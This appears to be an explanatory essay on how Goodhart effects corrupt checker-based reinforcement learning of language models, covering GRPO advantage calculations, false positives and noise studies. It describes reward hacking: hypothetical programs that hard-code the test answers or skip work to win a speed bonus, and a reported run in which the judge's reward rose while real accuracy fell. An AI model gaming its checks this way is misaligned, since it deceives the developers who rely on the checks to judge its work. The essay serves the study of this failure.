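# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in checker-based training

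## How a checker becomes a training signal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once someone optimizes for it. The law comes from economics, but it also applies to large language models, because developers now train them on the verdicts of automatic checkers, which are programs that run a solution against tests, inspect its source code, or have another language model grade it. The verdict is a proxy for the designer's goal, which is usually a correct solution. The two overlap a good deal, but training can still raise the pass rate faster than it raises correctness.

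Researchers distinguish four Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four work through the same loop, in which a model produces many solutions and the checker's verdicts determine which ones become more probable. This loop is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularizing the method.

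### Checkers and their errors

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, when the list has an even number of entries, the mean of the two middle values. The checker runs three tests, each on a short list of odd length. The list [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [9, 4, 7, 1, 5] should give 5, and [8, 6, 10] should give 8. A program that passes all three tests earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.

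Real training runs use test suites in much the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, describes a reward for competition programming that comes from running each program against predefined test cases.

A linter is a checker that inspects source code without running it and reports style faults and likely bugs. A developer can turn the report into a pass-or-fail result by requiring, for example, zero warnings. The closest analogue in *DeepSeek-R1* is a format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek weighted this reward equally with the accuracy reward.

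Another kind of checker is the grader, a language model that scores or accepts solutions, with or without a rubric or a reference answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline that used test cases to give feedback on coding problems and a model to judge whether free-form answers matched the reference. DeepSeek preferred rules wherever they were sufficient, and described them as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company left out neural reward models because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. The preference for rules is sensible, but "resistant" overstates the reliability of test suites. Gupta and Joshi report that unit tests accept incorrect programs and that rule-based checkers reject correct answers in unexpected formats.

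A checker can err in two ways. A false positive is a wrong solution that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A false negative is a correct solution that the checker rejects. On the median task, a program that mishandles even-length lists is a false positive, since no test contains such a list. A false negative would occur if the tests compared printed text and a correct program printed 2.0 when the expected output was 2. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar problem in mathematics, where a string-matching checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They also point out that the definition of an error depends on the goal. If the designer cares about valid reasoning as well as the final answer, a right answer reached through invalid reasoning is also a false positive.

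### From verdict to advantage

Shao and colleagues introduced a widely used version of the training loop, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy, in what follows, is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over solutions. The base policy is the same model before this training starts. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy samples a group of solutions to one task.
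2. The checker marks each solution 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each solution: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. A gradient step makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then samples the next group.

The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and compares each solution's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation because no second network is needed. In Shao and colleagues' experiments the rewards came from a learned reward model, but the same calculation works with rewards from a test suite.

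Suppose the policy writes eight median functions. Two pass, and six fail because some return the mean, some don't sort their input, and one crashes. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing function therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

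Of the two programs that passed, one is correct. The other sorts the list and returns the element at the middle position, which is right for odd lengths and wrong for even ones. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. Both programs get +1.73 because the calculation uses only the checker's verdict on each program. For the same reason, a correct program that the checker wrongly rejects gets −0.58, and the gradient step lowers its probability along with that of the program that crashed.

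The size of the push depends on how rare a pass is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage for pass/fail rewards in closed form. If p is the pass rate, a pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of eight with one pass, the pass gets about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
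|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone pass on a hard task gets the strongest reinforcement. A designer would want this if the pass is a real breakthrough, but not if it is a false positive, which would then get +2.65 with no correct program beside it. When all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the policy gets no gradient from that task in that round.

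Implementations differ in how they scale the advantage. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing by the group size, which gives the +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the group size minus one gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on this choice. The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. None of these versions gives a correct answer that passes the checker a larger advantage than a wrong answer that passes.

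### What the update reinforces

The algorithm assigns the advantage to a whole solution, but the gradient acts on tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an output gets the same advantage. In the program that fails on even-length lists, the faulty line that picks the middle element therefore gets the same push as the correct line that sorts the list. The objective also divides by the length of the output, so for the same advantage, each token in a longer output gets a smaller push.

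The loop can still work very well. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone, sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step. That gave 512 verdicts a step, or about 5.3 million over the run's 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The competition problems were a held-out check, meaning the results never fed the reward, so the gain is evidence that correctness rose along with the reward.

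Mroueh derives the policy that GRPO would reach in an idealized setting, where the policy can be any distribution and the algorithm solves each round exactly. In that setting, all passing solutions become more probable by the same factor, and all failing solutions become less probable by the same factor. Mroueh proves that the final pass rate is higher than the initial one. The only condition on the reward is that it is binary, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

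Suppose that on the median task the base policy writes a correct program 12.5% of the time and a wrong program that passes another 12.5% of the time, in line with the group of eight. Idealized training that raises the pass rate from 25% to 96% raises both kinds to 48%. The wrong share of passes, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, stays at one half throughout. Correctness rises by 35.5 points while the pass rate rises by 71, and wrong programs that pass become almost four times as common.

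In a real network, the share of passes that are wrong could rise or fall during training. The network uses the same parameters for all tasks, so a habit rewarded on one task can spread to others, and each round uses only a small random sample of what the policy can produce. The idealized result, in which the share stays constant, is useful mainly as a baseline. It shows that the pass rate overstates the gain even when training favours no false positive over any correct solution.

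### Selection, training and KL divergence

A developer can also use a checker without training anything, by selecting among solutions that a fixed policy already produces. The standard method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Training, by contrast, changes the distribution that solutions are drawn from. Each group of solutions comes from a policy that earlier verdicts have already shifted, and after thousands of rounds the policy may produce solutions that the base policy would almost never have written.

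Both methods apply pressure towards high reward. Researchers can measure this pressure by counting samples or training steps, but the most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the base policy. This is the average, over solutions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a solution's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

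The simplest case is a developer who keeps sampling until a program passes. If the base policy passes 25% of the time, each passing program becomes four times as probable, and the KL divergence from the base policy is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. In general, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the pass rate. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this rule and treats KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done".

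For best-of-n sampling the formula in common use is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and about 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The growth is slow. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, which is why OpenAI regards best-of-n as a method for applying only a little optimization.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although much of the earlier literature had treated it as exact. The bound is close when the score ranks solutions without ties and each solution is improbable, as when a grader gives finely graded marks to long programs. It can be far off when the score takes only two values, as with a pass/fail checker. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the formula increases without limit,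 but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. On the median task, which has a 25% pass rate, the ceiling is 1.39 nats. Best-of-16 reaches about 1.32 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Further samples add almost no pressure because nearly every batch already contains a pass.

Training has no such early ceiling in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against learned reward models using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n, both for the early gains and for the later damage. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare different methods, partly because a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the true score against the proxy score. Within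 a single method, KL gave clean trends, and it is still the usual scale. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, expresses optimization effort as a KL budget.

Developers also use KL to slow the policy's drift, by subtracting a penalty for distance from a reference model. The penalty's coefficient can be very small. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and in the later run DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Even with such a penalty, the policy can still end up far from the base model.

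### Four effects and four programs

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original form, which holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people start to rely on it for control. The catchier version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later, and Gao and colleagues credit it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

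Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a post of 30 December 2017 that Goodhart's law lumps together at least four mechanisms. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into the 2018 paper, according to MIRI's *New paper* announcement. The paper describes a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly, picks a metric, and permits only those states of the world whose metric clears a threshold. This setup also fits checkers, with the developer as the regulator, the possible solutions as the states, and the pass mark as the threshold.

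In a regressional effect, selecting solutions with high proxy values also selects for differences between the proxy and the goal, such as noise. In an extremal effect, optimization pushes solutions into a region where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In a causal effect, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so an intervention can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. In an adversarial effect, an agent with a different goal uses its knowledge of the proxy in a way that breaks the relation between the proxy and the original goal.

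Manheim and Garrabrant add that selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects, but causal effects require someone to intervene on the system. They also say that the effects often occur together. Their examples are mostly about regulators, teachers and wind speeds. In 2022, Gao and colleagues applied the four categories to learned reward models.

For checkers, the median task provides an example program for each of the four effects. Each program is wrong but gets a good verdict from its checker.

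- The odd-only program sorts the list and returns the element at the middle position. It passes all three tests and gives wrong answers on many even-length lists. It illustrates a regressional effect.
- The sampling program sorts short lists properly, but on long lists it draws a random sample and returns the sample's median. The three tests contain only short lists. It illustrates an extremal effect.
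- The polished program has type annotations, a tidy docstring and well-chosen names, and it draws no warnings from a linter, although the value it returns is not always the median. It illustrates a causal effect.
- The stored-answer program compares its input with the three test lists and returns 2, 5 or 8 when it finds a match. It illustrates an adversarial effect.

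## Regressional effects: wrong solutions that pass through noise and gaps

The odd-only median program illustrated the regressional effect, in which selecting on a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. A solution with a very high proxy value probably has both a high goal value and positive noise, so its goal value is predictably lower than its proxy value. They call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it occurs with any inexact measure.

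With a pass/fail checker, the goal value is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the proxy value is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The proxy exceeds the goal by 1 for a false positive, falls short by 1 for a false negative, and matches it otherwise. Selecting the solutions that pass keeps every false positive and discards every false negative, so the damage depends on how many of the passing solutions are false positives.

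### What a pass is worth

Let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions that pass, and b the false-positive rate. Of all solutions, a share pa is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and passes. Dividing the correct passes by all passes gives

P(correct given pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The wrong share of passes is one minus this number.

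Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 15% of wrong ones, so a = 1 and b = 0.15. If the policy solves a task half the time, 1,000 attempts contain 500 correct programs and 75 false positives, so a passing program has an 87% chance of being correct. If the policy solves a harder task 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 correct programs and about 143 false positives, and that chance falls to 26%.

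| Policy's rate of correct solutions | Pass rate | P(correct given pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 98% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 87% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 26% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 6% |

The checker is the same in every row. A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by a/b, here about 6.7, but on a hard task the odds start so low that a pass is still unreliable. On the task with a 5% success rate, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.6% for 90% of passing solutions to be correct. Developers most want to learn something from a pass on hard tasks, and GRPO also gives a lone pass its largest advantage there.

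False negatives matter less to this calculation. They lower a, and with it the odds that a pass is correct, but if b is zero, every pass is correct no matter how many good solutions the checker rejects. In measurements cited by Gupta and Joshi on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With the grader's figures, the formula gives a pass a 71% chance of being correct when the policy is right half the time, and a 12% chance when it is right 5% of the time.

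### Shrinkage in graders that give scores

Many graders give a mark on a scale, and selection then favours the highest marks. Gao and colleagues analyse this case with a true score X, independent noise Z, and an observed score equal to X + Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected true score of a solution with observed score s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose true quality averages 5 out of 10 with a variance of 4, and the grader adds noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. Half of the variance in marks then comes from real quality, so a solution marked 9, which is 4 points above average, has an expected quality only 2 points above average, or 7. The other 2 points are luck. If the developer grades each solution four times and averages the marks, the noise variance falls to 1, the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and an average mark of 9 corresponds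 to an expected quality of 8.2.

Under these assumptions, a higher mark always means higher expected quality. The selected solutions are worse on average than their marks indicate, but stronger selection still raises expected quality. Gao and colleagues use this as a diagnostic. In their experiments, the true score first rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed, so either the noise had a different distribution from the one they assumed or another Goodhart effect was present. The formula also holds approximately when the noise stays within a narrow range instead of being normally distributed.

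### Noise that changes and gaps that stay

The false-positive rate b can include two kinds of error. One kind varies from run to run. Flaky tests can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next, perhaps because of timing, and graders that sample their verdicts can be similarly inconsistent. The other kind comes from gaps in a test suite, which let the same wrong program pass every time.

In the median task, the base policy writes a correct program 12.5% of the time and the odd-only program another 12.5%. One wrong program in seven therefore passes, so b is about 14%, and a program that passes has a 50% chance of being correct. A second checker might test even-length lists properly but have a fault that makes it accept any wrong program on one run in seven. Its b would be the same, and a program that passes it once would also have a 50% chance of being correct.

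Running each checker twice distinguishes the flaky checker from the one with a fixed gap. If the developer requires two passes, the flaky checker accepts a wrong program only one time in 49, and P(correct given pass) rises to 87.5%. With the fixed gap, that probability stays at 50% after any number of runs, because the odd-only program passes every time.

Noise and fixed gaps also have different effects during training. Against the flaky checker, a wrong program earns an average reward of 1/7 and a correct one earns 1, so over many rounds the updates favour correct programs over all wrong ones. Against the fixed gap, the odd-only program also earns 1 and becomes more common along with the correct one. By the end of the idealized run on this task, correct and odd-only programs each made up 48% of the output, so 48 of every 52 wrong programs passed. The false-positive rate b had risen from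 14% to 92%, although the tests had not changed. For a fixed gap, b therefore depends on which wrong programs the policy writes as well as on the checker.

A fixed gap can have a regressional effect, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition does not require the difference between proxy and goal to be random. Gupta and Joshi would class the odd-only program as a systematic error, because the checker's mistake depends on a property of the solution. But the program was among the base policy's ordinary mistakes before anyone ran a test, and selection kept it because it passed the tests, as the correct program did. A test with an even-length list would close this gap, but a finite suite will usually have others.

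The effect is regressional as long as optimization only selects among errors the policy already makes. The share of passing solutions that are wrong then stays near the level expected from the base policy and the checker. If the policy learns to produce an error because the checker rewards it, so that false positives become more common relative to correct solutions, this is a different Goodhart effect.

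### The ceiling on resampling

Sampling repeatedly until a solution passes a pass/fail checker raises the chance of getting a pass, but not the chance that the passing solution is correct. Each sample comes from the same policy and faces the same checker, so P(correct given pass) is the same whether the first pass comes on the first attempt or the hundredth.

On the hard task from the table, with p = 0.05 and b = 0.15, one attempt yields a correct accepted program 5% of the time, a wrong accepted program 14% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Ten attempts raise these figures to 23% and 65%. With fifty attempts, a pass is practically certain, and the chance of a correct one levels off at 26%. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the extra attempts may well do the developer more harm than good.

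Across a mixed set of tasks, later passes are also less likely to be correct than early ones. Easy tasks tend to pass within an attempt or two, so the tasks still running after twenty attempts are mostly those that the policy rarely solves. On these tasks, a pass is the weakest evidence that the solution is correct.

Stroebl and colleagues described this limit for code in 2024. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, summarizes their result as a ceiling that no compute budget can raise, and adds that they studied the unit tests of two common Python benchmarks. If the grader gives scores, the developer may be able to raise the ceiling by setting a stricter pass mark. A stricter mark lowers both a and b, and the ceiling rises if b falls faster. Gupta and Joshi cite later theoretical work in which the attainable accuracy depends on how the grader behaves at marks so strict that almost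 no wrong solution passes. Measurements from few samples cannot predict that behaviour.

The ceiling assumes a fixed policy. Training changes p, so redrawn noise can harm training much less than it harms selection.

### Why redrawn noise mostly slows training

Consider a task on which errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. A correct solution earns an average reward of a, and a wrong one earns b. The average over the group is b + (a − b)p. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves (a − b)(1 − p) for a correct solution and −(a − b)p for a wrong one. A perfect checker would give 1 − p and −p. The noise has multiplied both by the same number,

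J = a − b = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, J is 0.7. With a quarter of solutions correct, the average advantages before any division by the standard deviation shrink from +0.75 and −0.25 to about +0.53 and −0.18. They keep their signs, so the policy still moves towards correct solutions, only more slowly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then adds a second factor that depends on the pass rate.

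Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a model of a whole training run. In its simplest form, with t for training time, η for the learning rate and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the rate of correct solutions changes as

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p climbs towards 1. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and p has no systematic drift. If J is negative, correct solutions disappear. Noise that leaves J above zero changes how fast p climbs but not where it ends up. By their estimate, J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect checker. Training cannot raise p on a task where p is exactly zero, since there is no correct solution to reinforce.

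To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped individual verdicts from a test suite to reach a chosen J. They ran each setting for 1,410 steps with five random seeds. Before this training, the language model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
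|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy changed direction at about the point the model predicts, but the evidence for equal final accuracy is much weaker because the runs stopped long before any of them levelled off. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning means lower accuracy when training ends. Rad and colleagues also show that a KL penalty weakens the prediction of equal final accuracy. A smaller J weakens the reward relative to the penalty, so noise then lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

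The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. This may be because, in the equation, a high false-positive rate makes the rewards in a group vary a lot when few solutions are correct, and dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the signal. At the untrained model's accuracy of 12.8%, a rough calculation shows learning starting more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. Late in training, learning is faster with only false positives, because a checker without false negatives gives nearly uniform rewards once most solutions are correct. The greater harm from false positives may therefore be limited to hard tasks and early training.

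### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated a good deal of noise in the test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of short exercises with three tests each, and rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they randomly chose whether to reverse all the test results for a whole group of solutions, and chose again each time training returned to the task. For the final evaluation, they used the real tests on 90 other problems.

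Without noise, the average score over two late evaluations was 0.890, up from 0.487 before training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within 1 percentage point of 0.890. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and the score dropped sharply when 40% or more of groups were reversed. These are point estimates, and at 20% noise the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

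Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It negates every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one, and the direction is still right in most rounds. Flipping results for individual solutions instead scrambles the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues compared the two at a rate of 10%, where J is 0.8 in both cases. Reversing whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, against 0.884 without noise. Reversing all the results of randomly chosen programs gave 0.863, and flipping single test results gave 0.852. Each of these two lower scores comes from only two seeds, but they suggest that J alone does not determine the outcome.

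Rad and colleagues saw larger losses at a similar J, and several differences between the experiments could explain this. They flipped individual verdicts, used a smaller model, and went through their problems only twice, so the noise on each task had little chance to average out.

Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Tolerance to noise evidently depends on the model as well as the checker.

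How much noise hurts also depends on the training recipe. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty, and no clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss came from the setup.

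Real graders make errors that these random flips don't model. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, and the cause of the decline is unclear. Independent noise would not normally cause it, but errors that the trained model learns to trigger could.

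### A fixed gap in real training

Plesner and colleagues did not model persistent blind spots, where the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang tested these blind spots by training the same model twice on the same tasks, once with a leaky test suite and once with a stronger one. Zhang preregistered the design, recording the main questions and thresholds before the data existed.

Both arms of the experiment used 250 MBPP tasks, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. In the leaky arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the original MBPP tests, about three per task. In the hardened arm, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the held-out check, Zhang ran extra tests on 292 tasks that neither arm had trained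 on.

During training, the main model's leaky arm earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than its hardened arm. On the held-out tasks, the hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both arms improved on the base model by roughly 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks. So the weak tests made training look considerably more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to the model's performance on held-out tasks.

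The training outputs show the same pattern. In the leaky arm, 49.97% of programs passed both sets of tests, and in the hardened arm, 50.42% passed the extra tests. The two arms produced good programs at nearly the same rate, and almost all the additional reward in the leaky arm went to programs that failed the extra tests.

#### The audit before training

Zhang could predict on which tasks training would most often reward wrong programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and measured the task's leakiness, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. During training, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives closely followed leakiness across tasks, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering), or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit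 flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

Leakiness was 15.30% over all tasks. Zhang calls this a false-positive rate, and Gupta and Joshi describe it as the share of samples rejected by the extra tests that the original tests accept. It is actually measured as a share of passes, so it corresponds to the wrong share of passes, not to b. Converting between them requires knowing how often the policy is right. If the original tests accept every correct program, a 15.3% wrong share of passes implies a b of about 18% when the policy is right half the time, but only about 4.5% when it is right a fifth of the time.

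The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main model's leaky arm that failed the extra tests, and found that about 48% were truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, disputed conventions or time limits. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the cases cluster on a limited number of tasks. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program. The figures for the other two models were 45% and 63%, but the audit behind the 63% was less thorough. The 15.30% therefore overstates how much wrong code the original tests let through.

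#### Errors the base models already made

The false positives could have come from the policy learning to exploit the weak tests or from mistakes it was already making. To find out, Zhang sampled the untrained base models on 11 task-specific error patterns that kept earning rewards, and again selected the outputs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 patterns, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the base models' false positives as among the trained models'. In the largest such pattern, all 55 programs the audit had confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so training had not converged on a single exploit.

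The share of false positives among rewarded programs showed no clear increase during training. In the main model, it averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. This was despite the fact that, in 11.9% of groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every such program failed the extra ones, so false positives received all the positive advantage. Zhang later ran the other two models for 800 steps with three seeds each and again found no growth. The test was sensitive enough to make this result informative for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but for the Llama model it would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

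The median example suggests that the share should stay flat. Zhang notes that the original MBPP tests separate right from wrong well enough for J to be positive, and in Rad and colleagues' model a positive J eventually eliminates wrong solutions. But that model assumes that all wrong solutions to a task are equally likely to pass. A wrong program inside a fixed gap always passes, so if correct programs always pass too, J is zero when comparing the two. Training can therefore remove the wrong programs that fail without changing the ratio of accepted wrong programs to correct ones, as in Mroueh's idealized result.

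The average may hide harm on some tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks that were themselves leaky, the main model scored 1.60 points lower in the leaky arm. This finding is weak because Zhang looked at this group only after seeing the data, five tasks account for most of the gap, and the leaky arm was 1.39 points ahead in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The study's main limitation is its scale. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the exercises are short, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a true held-out gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Larger models, longer runs or longer programs could give training more opportunity to find and spread errors that the base policy rarely makes. Zhang makes no claim about those conditions.

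## Extremal effects: solutions unlike those the checker was built for

Zhang's models mostly repeated mistakes they made before training, so the share of passing solutions that were wrong stayed roughly flat. An extremal effect starts when optimization produces solutions that the base policy rarely or never wrote. Developers judge a checker by how well it separates right from wrong solutions in a familiar population, such as human-written programs or samples from the base policy. Its verdicts may be much less reliable outside that population.

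Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of the effect. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that holds only near the data it came from. Their example is a relationship modeled with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are too small to notice in the observed range. In a change of regime, the proxy is right in the familiar region, but its relation to the goal is different elsewhere. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit.

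Answer length, an example Gao and colleagues use, illustrates model insufficiency. In a hypothetical case, the true quality of an answer is x − x²/20, where x is its length in hundreds of words, and a grader's training data contain only answers of 100 to 200 words. Over that range quality rises from 0.95 to 1.8, so a grader that awards x points is nearly right. True quality peaks at 5 at 1,000 words, where the grader awards 10 points, and falls to zero at 2,000 words, where the grader awards 20. Stronger selection therefore improves quality until answers reach 1,000 words and lowers it after that.

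### What becomes extreme when the score is 0 or 1

A pass/fail score has no extreme values, since a passing program earns 1 on the first day of training and 1 on the last. What can become extreme is the solution. The false-positive rate b then changes with the mix of wrong solutions that the policy writes:

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of wrong solutions that are of the first kind, b₁ is the share of that kind that passes, and so on. If the test suite doesn't change, b₁, b₂ and the rest stay the same. Training changes w₁, w₂ and the rest, so b, the share of all wrong solutions that pass, rises if wrong solutions shift towards kinds of error that the suite misses.

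In an extremal effect, a kind of wrong solution that was negligible in the base policy's output becomes common, and the share of passing solutions that are wrong rises along with b. In the idealized run on the median task, b rose only because the failing programs disappeared, so a rise in b alone isn't enough to diagnose an extremal effect.

### A median program that people don't write

The sampling program sorts short lists properly but, on a long list, returns the median of a random sample. Suppose the developer has already added even-length lists to the tests, so the suite catches every ordinary mistake. Out of 1,000 programs from the base policy, 600 are correct, 399 contain ordinary mistakes and fail, and one is the sampling program. Then b is 1/400, or 0.25%, and only one of the 601 passing programs is wrong. The test lists are all short, but that hardly matters for programs people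 write, because someone who gets the median right on short lists nearly always gets it right on long ones.

Now the developer also wants the programs to be fast. The developer gives a small bonus to the passing program that runs fastest on a list of a million numbers, and nobody checks the value it returns. The sampling program wins easily because it sorts perhaps 1,001 numbers instead of a million. The number it returns is typically about 16,000 places from the middle of the sorted list.

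Under GRPO, the size of the bonus barely matters. If seven correct programs earn 1 and the sampling program earns 1.01, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation magnifies the difference. The sampling program gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct program gets −0.38, the same as if only the sampling program had passed. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the sampling program's advantage would be less than +0.01.

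After many such rounds, 1,000 programs might consist of 300 correct ones, 650 sampling programs and 50 ordinary mistakes. The same correctness tests that looked nearly perfect before now have a false-positive rate of 93%, and 68% of the programs that pass are wrong.

This change of regime occurs when a program can become faster only by skipping numbers. A program must read every number in an unsorted list to guarantee the exact median. Before it reaches that limit, it can become faster and stay correct, for example by using a selection algorithm instead of a full sort.

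### The overoptimization experiment of 2022

The classic demonstration of this pattern comes from Gao and colleagues. Their setup is now dated, since it used models from the GPT-3 family and its checkers were reward models trained on preferences between answers. But the design solved a problem that every study of Goodhart effects faces, the expense of measuring the goal directly.

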